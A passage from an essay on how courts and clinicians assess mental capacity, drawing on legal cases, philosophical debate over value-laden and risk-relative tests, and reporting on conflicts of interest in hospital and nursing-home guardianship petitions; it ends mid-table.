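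C did not attend the trial, so the judge relied heavily on her daughters' evidence. One said that C had always lived for looks, money and her "sparkly" lifestyle, and did not want to grow old. The judge accepted that some people would think her decision unreasonable or even immoral. But he found that she had weighed it, and Boyle notes that the evidence about her values was central to that finding. Her refusal looked like a failure of reasoning to people who did not know what she cared about.

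*Starson v Swayze* reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 2003. Scott Starson, who had bipolar disorder, was exceptionally gifted in physics. He refused the drugs his psychiatrists proposed because he believed they would dull his thinking, and his work mattered to him more than anything. The psychiatrists found him incapable, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed. The Supreme Court held, by six to three, that the board had let its view of his best interests affect its finding on capacity. The majority said that a patient need not accept a psychiatrist's name for his condition, as long as he can recognise that the condition may be affecting him. The dissenting judges thought the board had enough evidence that he did not appreciate what would happen to him without treatment.

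These people won, but judges seldom overrule medical evidence in this way. Boyle contrasts their cases with one in Queensland, where a judge said that a woman refusing dialysis seemed to him able to decide, then recited the contrary views of three medical experts and found that she lacked capacity. He did not explain why his own impression was wrong. In Victoria, a tribunal member cut short a man's account of his life because she had a neuropsychologist's report and did not feel qualified to disagree with it. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back. When the tribunal listened to him, it found that he could manage his own money.

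### Whether the choice may count as evidence

In C's case, Mr Justice MacDonald said that the outcome of a decision "is not relevant" to capacity. An Australian judge said the same in 2018, citing both his judgment and *Starson*. Boyle thinks they went too far. The English authorities that MacDonald cited establish only that an unwise choice does not prove incapacity by itself, and the word "merely" in the Mental Capacity Act implies that such a choice may be evidence of it. In 1992 Lord Donaldson said, in a statement no court has overruled, that a choice most adults would not make becomes relevant if there are other reasons to doubt the person's capacity, and may then "tip the balance".

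Boyle has the stronger argument, and not only because legal authority supports it. A surprising choice is sometimes weak evidence of incapacity, and an assessor whom the law forbids to mention it will probably still be influenced by it and describe it as something else, such as a failure to weigh the relevant information.

The outcome would also still influence who gets assessed. The Court of Appeal's 2026 Haringey ruling makes this harder to avoid, because it obliges councils to act on a real doubt about capacity, and an alarming choice is a common reason for doubt. Lord Justice Baker, who had decided KK's case earlier in his career, gave the ruling. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, he reasoned that knowing whether a person can decide helps the council understand her needs more accurately, and he called the evidence of poor practice concerning. His two judgments are consistent,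 since Haringey is about when to assess capacity and KK's case is about how to assess it fairly.

English judges have said repeatedly that a person with capacity may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for no reason. Yet Butler-Sloss questioned Ms B's reasons in detail for an hour and a half before finding that she had capacity. *Comment on Re B* observes that this seems to contradict the earlier rule.

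### Whether anyone can define good weighing without values

One answer is that nobody can judge how a person weighs information without judging, to some extent, what that person should conclude from it.

1. To find that someone cannot weigh information, an assessor needs a standard of what weighing it properly would be.
2. That standard has to say how much certain facts ought to matter to a person, and not just whether she can remember and repeat them.
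3. A claim about what ought to matter is a value judgement, so no assessment of weighing is free of values.

*Unreasonable reasons* (Banner, 2012) supports the first two steps with an example. You tell a man at a crossing that a lorry is coming and going through the red lights. He understands you, and steps into its path. You would conclude that he had failed to use what you told him, but only because you assume that he wants to stay alive and so should have heeded the warning. Tests of his memory and vocabulary would not have revealed the failure.

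Banner's standard is deliberately weak. It requires some reasonable connection between what the man knows, what he values and what he does, but he need not choose well. She divides failures of that connection into those of belief, value and emotion.

An assessment of capacity can depend on a value without being biased. Findings of incapacity are usually least controversial when the patient does not believe a plain fact. One woman refused an emergency Caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted to have children and believed she had none, although she had two, both grown up. Any assessor who found these women incapable was applying the standard that people should believe plain facts about their own bodies, which hardly anyone would reject.

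The argument also applies to fewer patients than it first seems to. Many patients who lack capacity plainly cannot understand, remember or choose, so their assessors have little need for a theory of good weighing. Someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough. As Boyle says, this means choosing a point on a spectrum, and the choice depends on how much a society values freedom compared with protection. But a legislature or a court can make that choice once for everybody. The argument still applies to patients who understand perfectly well but make a choice that alarms their doctors.

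#### Depression, anorexia and faith

Banner takes an example from an earlier discussion of competence, in which a severely depressed woman needs an operation to remove an ovarian tumour. She can explain that she will probably die without it, but she doesn't care whether she lives or dies, and she refuses. An assessor who checks only her understanding and her logic would have to say that she has capacity. But most doctors would feel that her illness had caused her refusal.

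Anorexia creates a similar difficulty. *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins, 2023) describes Terence, a young man who knows that he is ill, dangerously thin and likely to die, but would rather die than gain weight. He passes the standard American capacity interview, goes home and starves to death. Hawkins based him loosely on real patients, one of whom said that death was preferable to gaining weight.

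Terence and a Jehovah's Witness who dies after refusing a blood transfusion both understand the facts and rank something above survival. Doctors ordinarily accept the Witness's refusal, and the leading American guidance distinguishes disbelief that comes from religion from disbelief that comes from delusion. That distinction can't rest on how strange or dangerous the choice is. Banner doubts that any standard of good values would separate values that come from illness from legitimate but unusual ones, such as religious commitments.

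English law in effect divides these cases by cause, since only an inability caused by an impairment of the mind or brain counts as incapacity. This protects a Jehovah's Witness, but it leaves open what to do about a Witness who is also depressed, or about someone who has had anorexia for so long that she regards it as part of who she is.

#### The defence of neutral procedure

Hawkins gives the reasoning behind neutrality, although she thinks it has been applied too rigidly to cases like Terence's. Once we accept that death can sometimes be a rational choice, we can't infer that a patient lacks capacity just because she chose it. We have to look at how she reached that decision. The neutrality rule exists because doctors used to override people whose values they did not share.

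Hass (2022), in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, replies that this neutrality is an illusion, because people adopt a procedure when they think it promotes something worthwhile. A rule that assessors must ignore a patient's values is itself a decision about those values, sometimes with fatal results. Hass is right about this, but a person can still apply a value-laden rule impartially. A football referee who enforces the offside rule isn't favouring a team, even though the rule reflects a view about what makes a good game. A defender of neutrality can therefore accept that capacity tests contain values and still insist that assessors should not judge patients less capable for having values different from their own.

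Some defenders try to do this by testing only for consistency, so that a choice counts against a patient when it conflicts with her own settled values. Hass raises two good objections. First, the test would find no inconsistency in a patient with lifelong severe depression who refuses treatment for a curable early cancer because the cancer will free them from the depression, since their values were never any different. Second, the test can penalise people for coming to their senses. Somebody who has ignored her health for years and sees things differently after nearly dying would look inconsistent, even though her judgement had improved.

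Another defence relies on the difference between having an ability and using it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether ordinary people recognise this difference. In one experiment, 364 participants each read a story about someone agreeing to surgery, to sex or to a police search. In the surgical version, some read that Marvin, who agrees to an ankle operation, could weigh the pros and cons and did so, some that he could but didn't bother, and some that he was incapable of it. Participants were less likely to regard the consent as valid when the person lacked the ability, but not when the person had the ability and didn't use it.

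Popular opinion does not settle what the law should be, and the participants judged people who agreed rather than people who refused. But the distinction does resolve the oddity in Ms B's case. She was entitled to refuse without a reason provided that she could have weighed reasons, and the judge asked for her reasons to find out whether she could. The difficulty is that an assessor can observe an ability only when someone uses it, so a capable patient who doesn't bother to explain herself looks much like one who has no explanation to give.

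#### Adding values to the test

If people like Terence pass the usual tests, the tests may omit something. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose adding a fifth ability to the American list. A patient would need to have values and be able to draw on them, reason with them about what to do, and act on the result. An assessor would find incapacity on this ground only if the impairment was substantial and resulted from something wrong in the mind or brain. The second condition is meant to protect people whose values are merely unusual.

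The proposal works well for the woman with the ovarian tumour, who either has no values that bear on the decision or can't reach them because of her depression. It also works for some people with anorexia. One patient recalled desperately wanting to eat the melon her mother had brought to the hospital, then shaking and wanting to throw it across the room. She had decided to eat but could not do so. By contrast, a person who wants surgeons to remove a healthy limb because it feels alien, and who compares life with and without it, would be judged to have capacity even though the wish is strange.

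Terence would probably pass too. If he really ranks thinness above life, without inner conflict, he has a value, reasons from it and acts on it. Harcarik and colleagues say no blanket verdict on anorexia is possible and assessors would need long conversations with each patient. Their criterion respects neutrality, but in doing so it changes little for the most troubling patients.

Harcarik and colleagues also discuss an objection from Appelbaum, who helped devise the American list. Before adding a criterion, he wants to know whether it identifies people who are impaired without including people who are not, and whether different assessors would apply it in the same way. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they have no data on this, but reply that the lack of data is no reason to keep the present test either. Appelbaum's worry seems more pressing when the assessor has already recommended the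 treatment, since the claim that a patient cannot access her values is at least as hard to check as the claim that she lacks insight.

Hawkins goes further and redefines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. As Harcarik and colleagues summarise her proposal, an assessor could find incapacity if there was good evidence that the patient was making a serious mistake about her own good, and if she had a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Terence would meet these conditions for incapacity, and so would Donna, another of Hawkins's patients. Donna was an artist who had adapted happily to losing one leg and accepted the amputation of the second, but refused even routine antibiotics after her husband came to the hospital to say he was leaving her.

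The surgeon thinks Mrs Marsh is making a serious mistake, and she may have early dementia, so the obvious danger is that he could tick both boxes without listening to her. Hawkins would have to answer that the interests in question are the patient's own, so the evidence must come from her life. Donna's life suggested that she would recover from the shock and be glad to be alive, whereas Mrs Marsh nursed a helpless husband for two years and knows what she is refusing. An assessor who took the proposal seriously would treat the two women differently, but one who was in a hurry, or sure that he was right, might not.

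### Whether danger should raise the standard

Values also enter through the risk-relative standard. Its best-known defence is the 1989 book *Deciding for Others*, in which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that anyone who sets a standard for capacity is balancing a patient's welfare against her right to run her own life. On their view, a low standard is enough when a choice risks little harm, but the patient should have to show more capacity when it risks death for no comparable gain. Lord Donaldson put a similar idea into English law three years later, in the judgment that Butler-Sloss quotes: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The 2005 Act contains no such rule.

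Under the standard, whether Mrs Marsh has capacity can depend on which answer she gives. Suppose she is rather muddled but follows the main points. Her modest abilities are sufficient if she agrees to the amputation, because that choice is safe, but not if she refuses, because that choice is dangerous. This seems absurd, since she is answering the same question and needs the same facts either way.

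Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argued in 1990 that a patient's ability is a fact about the patient and doesn't shrink when she disagrees with her doctors. They thought the doctors' real concern is that her refusal seems seriously irrational, so the doctors should say so and defend overriding it on that ground. Mark Wicclair made a related criticism, that making a finding risk-relative confuses what a patient can do with what others should allow.

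Ian Wilks defended the asymmetry with an analogy from tightrope walking. An acrobat who falls now and then may be good enough to cross with a net but not without one, although his skill is the same both times. Similarly, a trainee pilot can be competent in a simulator but not yet competent to carry passengers, because "competent" means making few enough mistakes for the task. Culver and Gert could reply that the acrobat's skill has not changed, only our willingness to let him try. Both descriptions are accurate. Wilks's fits how we use the word "competent", but it requires someone to decide how many falls are acceptable, and measuring the acrobat's skill cannot settle that.

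The asymmetry in the case of the muddled Mrs Marsh may lie in when her doctors check her capacity, not in her abilities. If she says yes, they see little point in checking whether she can decide, since the operation would almost certainly go ahead either way. This explanation removes the absurdity, but it means that doctors shouldn't record a muddled patient's "yes" as valid consent when they don't know whether it was valid.

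Keeping the required ability fixed, but requiring more certainty that the patient has it when the danger is greater, avoids the puzzle in much the same way. But either version gives the surgeon considerable power, because his own estimate of the danger determines how much Mrs Marsh must prove. The surgeon in Ms B's case sincerely believed that she would be throwing away a life she could come to value, and if his estimate had set the standard, she might never have met it.

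### Giving up the threshold

Some critics conclude that the concept of capacity is beyond repair. Fogal and Schwan's *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* begins with two imaginary patients, Hansel and Gretel. Each is 40, somewhat paranoid, and recovering from a blood infection that started in a big toe. Each distrusts the doctors, doubts that the toe needs to be amputated, and refuses the operation. Their abilities are identical, but Hansel has other illnesses, so another infection would almost certainly kill him, while doctors could treat another infection in Gretel.

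Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should override one patient's choice, Hansel's, and respect another's, Gretel's. A risk-relative test gives that result by finding that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But Hansel governs himself exactly as well as Gretel does, and his diabetes doesn't affect how freely he decides. The doctors are overriding a partly autonomous man for his own good, and the finding of incapacity lets them avoid saying so. Removing risk from the test doesn't help, because under any single threshold both patients would then pass or both would fail.

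One proposal would replace the yes-or-no finding with a validated scale of how autonomous a decision is. Doctors would openly weigh the score against the patient's welfare, her values, the harm of forcing treatment on her, and fairness. If her score passed a high threshold that most adults could reach, her decision would stand whatever the consequences.

Somebody who thinks the law should set the same standard for everyone could reject the verdict on the two patients. They would say that if Gretel can decide about her toe, Hansel can make his own decision too, and that he is entitled to risk his life. Fogal and Schwan invite sceptics to construct their own pair of cases, but anyone who objects to the sliding scale on principle will give the same answer about any pair.

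A second reply is that the new scheme would weaken a safeguard. At present a surgeon has to show that a patient lacks some ability before he can put her welfare first. Under the new scheme, he could admit that she was fairly autonomous and still override her because the stakes were high. Fogal and Schwan answer that patients are also wrongly overridden under the present system, which disguises the reasons. They have a point, because a relative or a judge can dispute "We overrode him because he would have died" more easily than "He lacks capacity", which looks like a test result. But if the person weighing the considerations also wants to operate, each extra consideration gives him another way to bias the result, and greater openness would help only if somebody else read his written reasons.

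There would still be a threshold above which patients could not be overridden, and doctors and patients would argue about who had reached it. Fogal and Schwan also leave the law aside, although it prevents a surgeon from acting on his own view of the balance.

In 2014, the United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that no state may use a real or supposed deficit in mental capacity to deny a person the legal right to decide. It objected that functional tests are applied mainly to disabled people and assume an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works. It called on states to abolish substitute decision-making and give people whatever support they need to make their own decisions. If nobody can discover what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation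 of her will and preferences, not on their view of her best interests.

The committee's second objection fits much of the evidence, including the five experienced doctors who could barely agree on whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease had capacity. Support also works in some cases, as it did for Mr Jackson once he had a sign-language interpreter. The difficulty is with people whom support doesn't help. In the second version of her conversation, Mrs Marsh refuses the operation but talks about the walks she will take when her foot has healed. Someone has to decide whether her refusal or her hopes express her will, and a surgeon who wants to operate can sincerely decide that her will is to go on living. He would then be exercising much the same discretion as he does when he assesses capacity.

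Governments have mostly not followed the committee. Boyle cites a review which found that every law reform body in the English-speaking world that had considered the committee's view chose to keep some form of substitute decision-making, with a capacity test to determine when it applies. This is good evidence that capacity tests will last a long time, but it does not prove the committee wrong.

### What is left of bias

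If judging how someone weighs information always involves values, nobody can fault an assessor just for using them, but it still matters whose values they are. Parliament decided that adults may make unwise decisions, and that an assessor may find incapacity only if it is more likely than not. These are value judgements, and the UN committee thinks some of them unjust, but they apply to every patient and the surgeon can't adjust them. He is biased when his findings depend on something outside the legal standard, such as his opinion of the operation, his fear of blame or his dislike of the patient.

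He can partly check this by imagining that Mrs Marsh had given equally good answers and agreed with him. If he would then have been satisfied, he needs to explain the difference. Her odd choice may be some evidence that she lacks capacity, and the danger may justify a more careful assessment. If he has allowed for both and still thinks she can't weigh the risks, his own preference is the most likely remaining explanation.

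The check won't resolve every case, because the legal standard is vague. Two careful assessors could agree about everything Terence said and still disagree about whether he had weighed his death or merely mentioned it. Both could be following the law, which doesn't specify how much his death has to matter to him. Each assessor would then have to rely on their own sense of what a sane person could want, and one who sympathised with Terence would be no more neutral than one who was appalled.

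## The conflict of interest when the assessor would then decide

Mrs Marsh's surgeon might listen to her carefully, apply the law correctly and find that she lacks capacity, and her daughter could still wonder whether he found this because he wanted to operate. His notes wouldn't settle the question, because in a borderline case another careful assessor could have reached the opposite finding. Her suspicion comes from his position, since he recommended the operation and may also decide whether it goes ahead.

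### Conflict of interest and bias

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished two interests in positions like this one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role requires him to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is something else he might want, such as money. Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest".

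The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, adds that a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. It is therefore different from bias. A surgeon who despises risk-takers may be biased against them but has no conflict of interest if he gains nothing from the decision. A surgeon with a great deal to gain has a conflict even if she judges every patient soundly.

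The National Academies defend treating a professional's position as a conflict of interest even when he has done nothing wrong. They argue that outsiders can rarely discover his motives, and those able to judge his decision may only be able to do so after the harm has happened. Many decisions are also close calls, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who made them. The same reasoning applies to capacity assessments, since a verdict alone doesn't reveal the assessor's motive.

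### Judging one's own cause

Lawyers have a much older rule, that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. Orth (2023) traces it to the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law. The leading English case, *Bonham's Case* (1610), was about doctors. London's College of Physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised without its licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that its officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. His objection was about more than money. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012) points out that the college apparently kept part of the fines, but that Coke objected at least as strongly to imprisonment, which earned it nothing.

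Modern courts can disqualify a judge without proof of actual bias. American federal judges must withdraw from a case if their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Under the English test of apparent bias, a judge must not sit if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias.

These tests are for judges, and English guidance expressly gives the surgeon the job of assessing his own patient. If someone applied them to him anyway, he could borrow a defence from American law, but it would fit his case poorly. The Supreme Court has held that the opinions a judge forms while hearing a case do not generally count as bias, because he acquired them by doing his work. The surgeon also formed his opinion about the amputation by doing his work, which was examining Mrs Marsh's foot. But that opinion concerns the foot, and he now has to judge her ability to decide, so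 he is more like a judge who advised one side to bring the claim.

### What an assessor may stand to gain

The interests that could sway an assessor are mostly ordinary, and nearly all of them can favour either finding.

| Interest | When a finding of incapacity serves it | When a finding of capacity serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing one's advice followed | The patient refuses the operation | The patient accepts it, and a doubt would hold things up |
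| Freeing a bed | She won't go to a nursing home | She wants to leave today |
| Avoiding blame | She may die if he respects her refusal | She may sue if he treats her by force |
| Relief from worry | He would lie awake wondering if she had fallen | She frightens the staff, who want her gone |
| Money | She will pay for the treatment, or a guardian will pay her debts | Caring for her would cost more than it brings in |
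| Control | He could plan her care without negotiating | He would rather not be responsible for her choices |

Policies on conflicts of interest usually concentrate on money. According to the National Academies, this is because money is easier to measure and regulate fairly than other interests, not because it corrupts more. A salaried surgeon in an English hospital may earn nothing extra from operating on Mrs Marsh, so he would have no financial interest to declare, and he would not be asked to declare any dread of the inquest.

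Fear of blame can affect even an assessor who will never make the patient's decisions. *‘You’re going to wish that doesn’t happen to you’* (Hoerner, Gutowski and Schencker, 2025), a Chicago Tribune investigation, describes a man in his early sixties who came under guardianship after complications of alcoholism left him unable to understand or say much. He recovered, and in 2024 the state guardian asked the court to release him, reporting that he was completely independent and showed no sign of confusion. The doctor who evaluated him wanted a second opinion, but the second doctor balked at evaluating him. She told his guardian that she feared for her licence if he "were to commit a crime". More than a year after the request, he was still under guardianship.

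### Debts, hospital beds and guardianship

The best-documented financial conflicts come from American guardianship, which often gives the guardian control of the person's money as well as her care.

Lillian Palermo, a retired insurance executive in New York, had arranged for her husband to make her decisions if she no longer could. She developed dementia and moved into a nursing home. Governing's *To Collect Debts, Nursing Homes Are Seizing Control over Patients*, an extract from a 2015 New York Times report, recounts that her husband disputed bills that had suddenly doubled her share of the costs, and complained that staff had dropped her. He then found a petition on her bed in which the nursing home asked a court to put a stranger in charge of her and her money. CBS News' *How nursing homes collect debts* adds that the home dropped the petition after the two sides sorted out the billing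 and it cashed his cheque. Its lawyer called guardianship "a legitimate means to get the nursing home paid".

For the same report, researchers at Hunter College examined a random sample of 700 guardianship cases filed in Manhattan. The ABA Journal's *Nursing homes seek guardianships of patients to ensure the bills get paid* gives the period as 2002 to 2012. Fierce Healthcare's *Latest technique for medical bill collection* reports that nursing homes brought 12.4% of the cases (about 87) and hospitals 16.1% (about 113). Adult protective services brought about 40%, and friends and relatives about a quarter.

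Not all of those 87 cases were about debts. Lawyers who knew the system told the Times that nursing homes used petitions mainly to collect bills, but the sample doesn't show how often. Some homes may have suspected a relative of stealing, or had a resident with nobody to apply for public funding for her. In *Letter to the New York Times Editor*, Levitin, a lawyer for nursing homes, replied that residents also need to be able to pay for their care. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *To Collect on Bills, Some Nonprofit Nursing Homes Seize Control of Residents*, Justice Hunter, a New York judge, made nursing homes bear the legal costs of two debt-driven petitions in 2006 and 2007, because the legislature had not meant the law for that purpose. But in a later case he appointed a guardian for a 94-year-old with $240,000 in the bank, and told the guardian to investigate whether someone had been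 exploiting her.

Mrs Palermo did have dementia, and the home might well have proved that she lacked capacity. The home would not have become her guardian. Its interest showed in the timing of the petition and in the attempt to replace a husband who was disputing the bill. New York legislators have tried to stop nursing homes from petitioning for guardianship mainly to collect debts, with an exception for residents who need a guardian to obtain public funding and have nobody else. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3523A* (2021), one of five versions introduced between 2015 and 2024, never left committee.

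The Richmond Times-Dispatch (2019) investigated a Virginia lawyer who represented hospitals and nursing homes when they asked courts to declare patients incapacitated, and who then became those patients' guardian. He had more than 100 people in his care, while the ideal under Virginia law was 20 for each full-time worker, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU says Times-Dispatch series on guardianship process is ‘out-of-context’* (2019). He answered that his firm did more for these low-income people than anyone else he knew of. That may be true, and even the state senator who proposed a law against such conflicts acknowledged to Balch (2020) that guardians were scarce. But two other large hospital systems in the state barred the lawyers who brought their petitions from serving as guardians, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *The Issue of Guardianship and the Contribution of a Newspaper*.

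The Chicago investigation found 369 petitions that hospitals in and around the city had filed in 18 months. One patient, Brian Sivley, was a 36-year-old with physical disabilities who had just moved into his first apartment. After a fall, he refused to go from Northwestern Memorial Hospital to a nursing home. A hospital doctor judged him unable to appreciate the risks of going home, and the hospital petitioned for temporary guardianship. It took him a year, with help from a disability organisation's lawyers, to regain the right to make his own decisions. The hospital withdrew its request for a longer guardianship after he gave a former teacher power of attorney, so no court ruled on whether the doctor had been right.

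Another hospital nominated a patient's mother as guardian, then withdrew her name when she objected to the nursing home it had chosen. It nominated someone else, and the patient went to that home. Whether or not the finding of incapacity was correct, the hospital's interest affected the choice of decision-maker.

Hospitals reply that they rarely seek guardianship. Northwestern put the rate at "0.000175%" of more than 200,000 patients, but its 35 petitions would be 0.0175% of 200,000. VCU Health, the Virginia system, counted fewer than 40 cases among nearly 40,000 patients. Both rates are low, but most patients get better and go home without an argument, so a fairer comparison would be with patients who had nowhere agreed to go and whose capacity was in doubt. The number of petitions also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Chicago Medical Center filed 68, while Cook County's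 main public hospital filed five, although about half of its patients had Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. The University of Chicago attributed its number to how ill and vulnerable its patients were.

A judge decided each of these cases, but advocates told Hoerner and colleagues that judges often have little to go on besides the hospital's own medical evaluation. The judge in charge of Cook County's guardianship cases said that the standard of proof was high, but that judges rely heavily on the doctors' reports. Only seven of the guardianships, about 2%, left the patient some control. Hoerner and Gutowski report in *New safeguards approved for Illinois hospitals' adult guardianship cases* that the share was more than 20% in the county public guardian's office, though its clients may have been less impaired.

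Illinois lawmakers responded in 2026 by approving a bill that requires an institution proposing a private guardian to tell the court how it tried to reach the patient's relatives. They had dropped a requirement that the guardian first meet the patient. *It's now signed into law* (Miller, 2026) reports that the governor signed another law that July, which requires the state to ensure that the employees who screen people before admission to a nursing home have no conflicts of interest.

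### How the finding removes the usual check

Doctors often have conflicts of interest. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a reason to recommend operations, but his patient can refuse or ask another doctor. Refusing protects her from a bad recommendation even if she doesn't know whether it came from greed or an honest mistake.

A finding of incapacity takes that protection away. The surgeon gains the power to decide, and Mrs Marsh, who has the most reason to object, loses much of her standing to do so. If she complains, staff may take her complaint as another sign of confusion. She can still go to the Court of Protection, but she will usually need someone to conduct the case for her. In the United States, a guardian may control the money that someone in her position would spend on a lawyer. A lawyer at the organisation that helped Sivley said that ending a guardianship seems harder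 than getting one.

The finding can even produce evidence in its own favour, as it did when it caused some of Ms B's wavering.

The National Academies list the factors that make a conflict of interest severe. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the professional has wide discretion. The potential harm is greater when the primary interest matters a great deal, many decisions are at stake, and the professional answers to nobody. An assessor has wide discretion over whether a patient can "use or weigh" information. He also answers to fewer people than most professionals do, because the person most likely to complain is the patient he has just declared unable to judge the matter.

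The danger is greatest for patients who waver or give up arguing, since a judge may never hear their cases.

### The case for combining the roles

Vermeule thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own cause is only half true. American legislators set their own salaries, federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay, and medical boards investigate doctors and then rule on the charges. He argues that impartiality is one good among several, and that anyone who wants more of it should say what would be given up to get it. Applied to capacity assessment, his arguments make a strong case for leaving it with the treating clinician.

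One drawback of using an outside assessor is that they know less about the patient. Vermeule observes that people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to inform themselves about it. The surgeon has seen Mrs Marsh every morning for a week and knows when her painkillers make her drowsy. A visiting assessor might see her at a bad hour and not realise it. Suppose 100 patients have refused treatment and 20 of them lack capacity. Their own doctor knows them well but leans towards overriding them, so he wrongly finds 25% of the capable patients incapable and misses only 5% of the incapable ones. A visiting assessor has no stake but knows less, and misjudges 20% of each group.

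| | Capable patients overridden | Incapable patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | 20 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| Visiting assessor | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |

Compared with the doctor, the visitor saves four capable people from a wrongful finding of incapacity but leaves three more incapable people without protection. If C is the wrong of overriding a capable person and H is the harm of leaving an incapable one to decide, she does better only if 4C is greater than 3H. When C is 60, she is the better choice if H is 40 and the worse one if H is 90. Her impartiality would bring no benefit if she got 25% of each group wrong, because she would override as many capable patients as the doctor does and miss five incapable ones to his one.

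Another reason to let interested parties judge is that independent judges take time and money. Vermeule points out that players in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments call their own lines because nobody can afford umpires for every match. Each player judges the balls on her own side, so both have some reason to be fair. A ward lacks this mutual check because Mrs Marsh never gets to judge the surgeon.

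A third drawback of separating the two roles is that it can weaken the assessor's motivation, which Vermeule calls "energy". A doctor who will have to deal with the consequences has a reason to notice that a patient is confused. If raising a doubt meant filling in a referral and waiting for a stranger, the doctor might decide that the patient seemed fine. The House of Lords committee heard that services already used the presumption of capacity to avoid getting involved.

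An outsider is not necessarily impartial either. Vermeule argues that in some settings every possible judge has an interest, so moving the decision to someone else only changes whose interest influences it. The doctor who feared for her licence, for example, was an outsider, and an assessor who depends on a hospital for her next appointment has a reason to please it.

I don't want to overstate the first of these arguments, though, because on an American or English ward the treating doctor is often a stranger too.

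A geriatrician told Hoerner and colleagues that hospital physicians may have no history with a patient and no first-hand knowledge of how she manages at home.

The strongest reason for involving the surgeon is that he will perform the operation. English law protects him only if he reasonably believes that Mrs Marsh lacks capacity, and he shouldn't operate on a woman he thinks can refuse just because a visiting assessor has signed a form. This is a reason to let him block a finding of incapacity, but it doesn't justify letting him make one alone.

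### An emergency, a bath and an amputation

When an ambulance brings in a man who is unconscious and bleeding, the doctor who treats him must also judge his capacity. The conflict hardly matters, because the man's incapacity is so obvious that the doctor's interests have little room to affect the judgment. Courts have a similar exception, the rule of necessity, which allows a judge to hear a case when virtually every other available judge would have the same disqualifying interest (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*). Vermeule doubts that the rule is always necessary, since a court could decline to hear the case. A doctor doesn't have that option when doing nothing would kill the patient.

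The case is much harder when a woman has taken an overdose and is awake and refusing the antidote. The doctor's fear of blame is then greatest, and he has no time to call anyone. If her capacity is truly in doubt, it still seems right that he should decide about treatment that can't wait, because if he wrongly gives her the antidote, she will be alive to challenge his decision. Without a real doubt about capacity, the same reasoning would justify overriding every dangerous refusal.

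Outside assessment takes far too much time to use for every decision as small as whether to have a bath. If a care home has 40 residents who each face ten small decisions a day, and each assessment takes 20 minutes, the home would need about 133 hours of assessors' time daily. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, warn that rule-makers can overestimate conflicts as well as miss them, typically by ignoring the harm that a prohibition does. A resident who wrongly loses the say over one bath has not lost much, but the same care worker may make the same judgement unchecked every day for years, and a year of unwanted baths is serious. Someone could check the pattern of these judgements now and then in a small fraction of the time needed to check each one.

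The defence of combined roles is weakest for Mrs Marsh's amputation. Unless infection is spreading fast, the surgeon has days to find another assessor, and a few hours of that person's time are a small burden compared with the loss of a leg or a life. Vermeule himself advises adding precautions until the burden of the next one outweighs its benefit, which supports adding this one. A wrongful amputation is also permanent, which raises C as well as H. If C is 120 and H is 90, the visitor in the example does better than the treating doctor.

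Waiting is also dangerous, because gangrene can make a clear-headed patient delirious, and the surgeon might then treat her case as an emergency and make the decision himself. If Mrs Marsh has capacity now, she needs somebody to establish that early and help her record her refusal. In England, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment is binding only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed.

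### Whether a duty to act in her best interests is enough

The surgeon could reply that he gains nothing from a finding of incapacity, since he would then have a duty to act in Mrs Marsh's best interests and couldn't lawfully amputate to spare himself worry or to free a bed.

According to Dogwood, the Virginia lawyer was also under court order to decide in his patients' best interests, and medical ethicists still saw a conflict. Such a duty governs how someone uses the power to decide. It applies only after the finding that gives him that power, so it can't make the finding accurate.

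The surgeon's good intentions may even strengthen the pull towards finding that Mrs Marsh lacks capacity, because he believes the operation is best for her and that finding would allow him to perform it. He might say that he has no private interest and is torn between two duties, to protect her life and to respect her choice. The National Academies call that a conflict of obligation, in which neither duty clearly comes first. In English capacity law, however, her ability to decide comes before anyone's view of her welfare. While he is assessing that ability, his primary interest is a correct finding, and his wish to save her, though admirable, is a secondary interest.

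The duty to act in Mrs Marsh's best interests reduces what the surgeon stands to gain from finding that she lacks capacity. If he took it seriously, he would have to ask what she would want. He might conclude that he shouldn't operate even if she lacked capacity, and then he would have little reason to prefer that finding. But unless the case reaches a court, he is usually also the person who works out what her best interests are, and he would do so after recommending the amputation.

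## What makes an assessment independent, and how well the safeguards work

Since the surgeon's good faith isn't enough, Mrs Marsh's hospital might ask someone else to assess her capacity. It could ask his junior, who was in the room when he recommended the amputation, or a psychiatrist at the same hospital, who would have twenty minutes for the assessment and would work from the surgeon's notes. Neither would operate on her, but most people would hesitate to call either of them independent.

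### Five parts of independence

A fully independent assessor meets five requirements:

1. She has no stake in the result.
2. She had no part in the recommendation that the patient disputes.
3. Nobody with an interest in the result chose her or pays her.
4. She has her own access to the person and the evidence.
5. She answers to a reviewer whom the person can reach.

An assessor can meet any one of these and fail the other four.

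| The one requirement met | How it might happen to Mrs Marsh |
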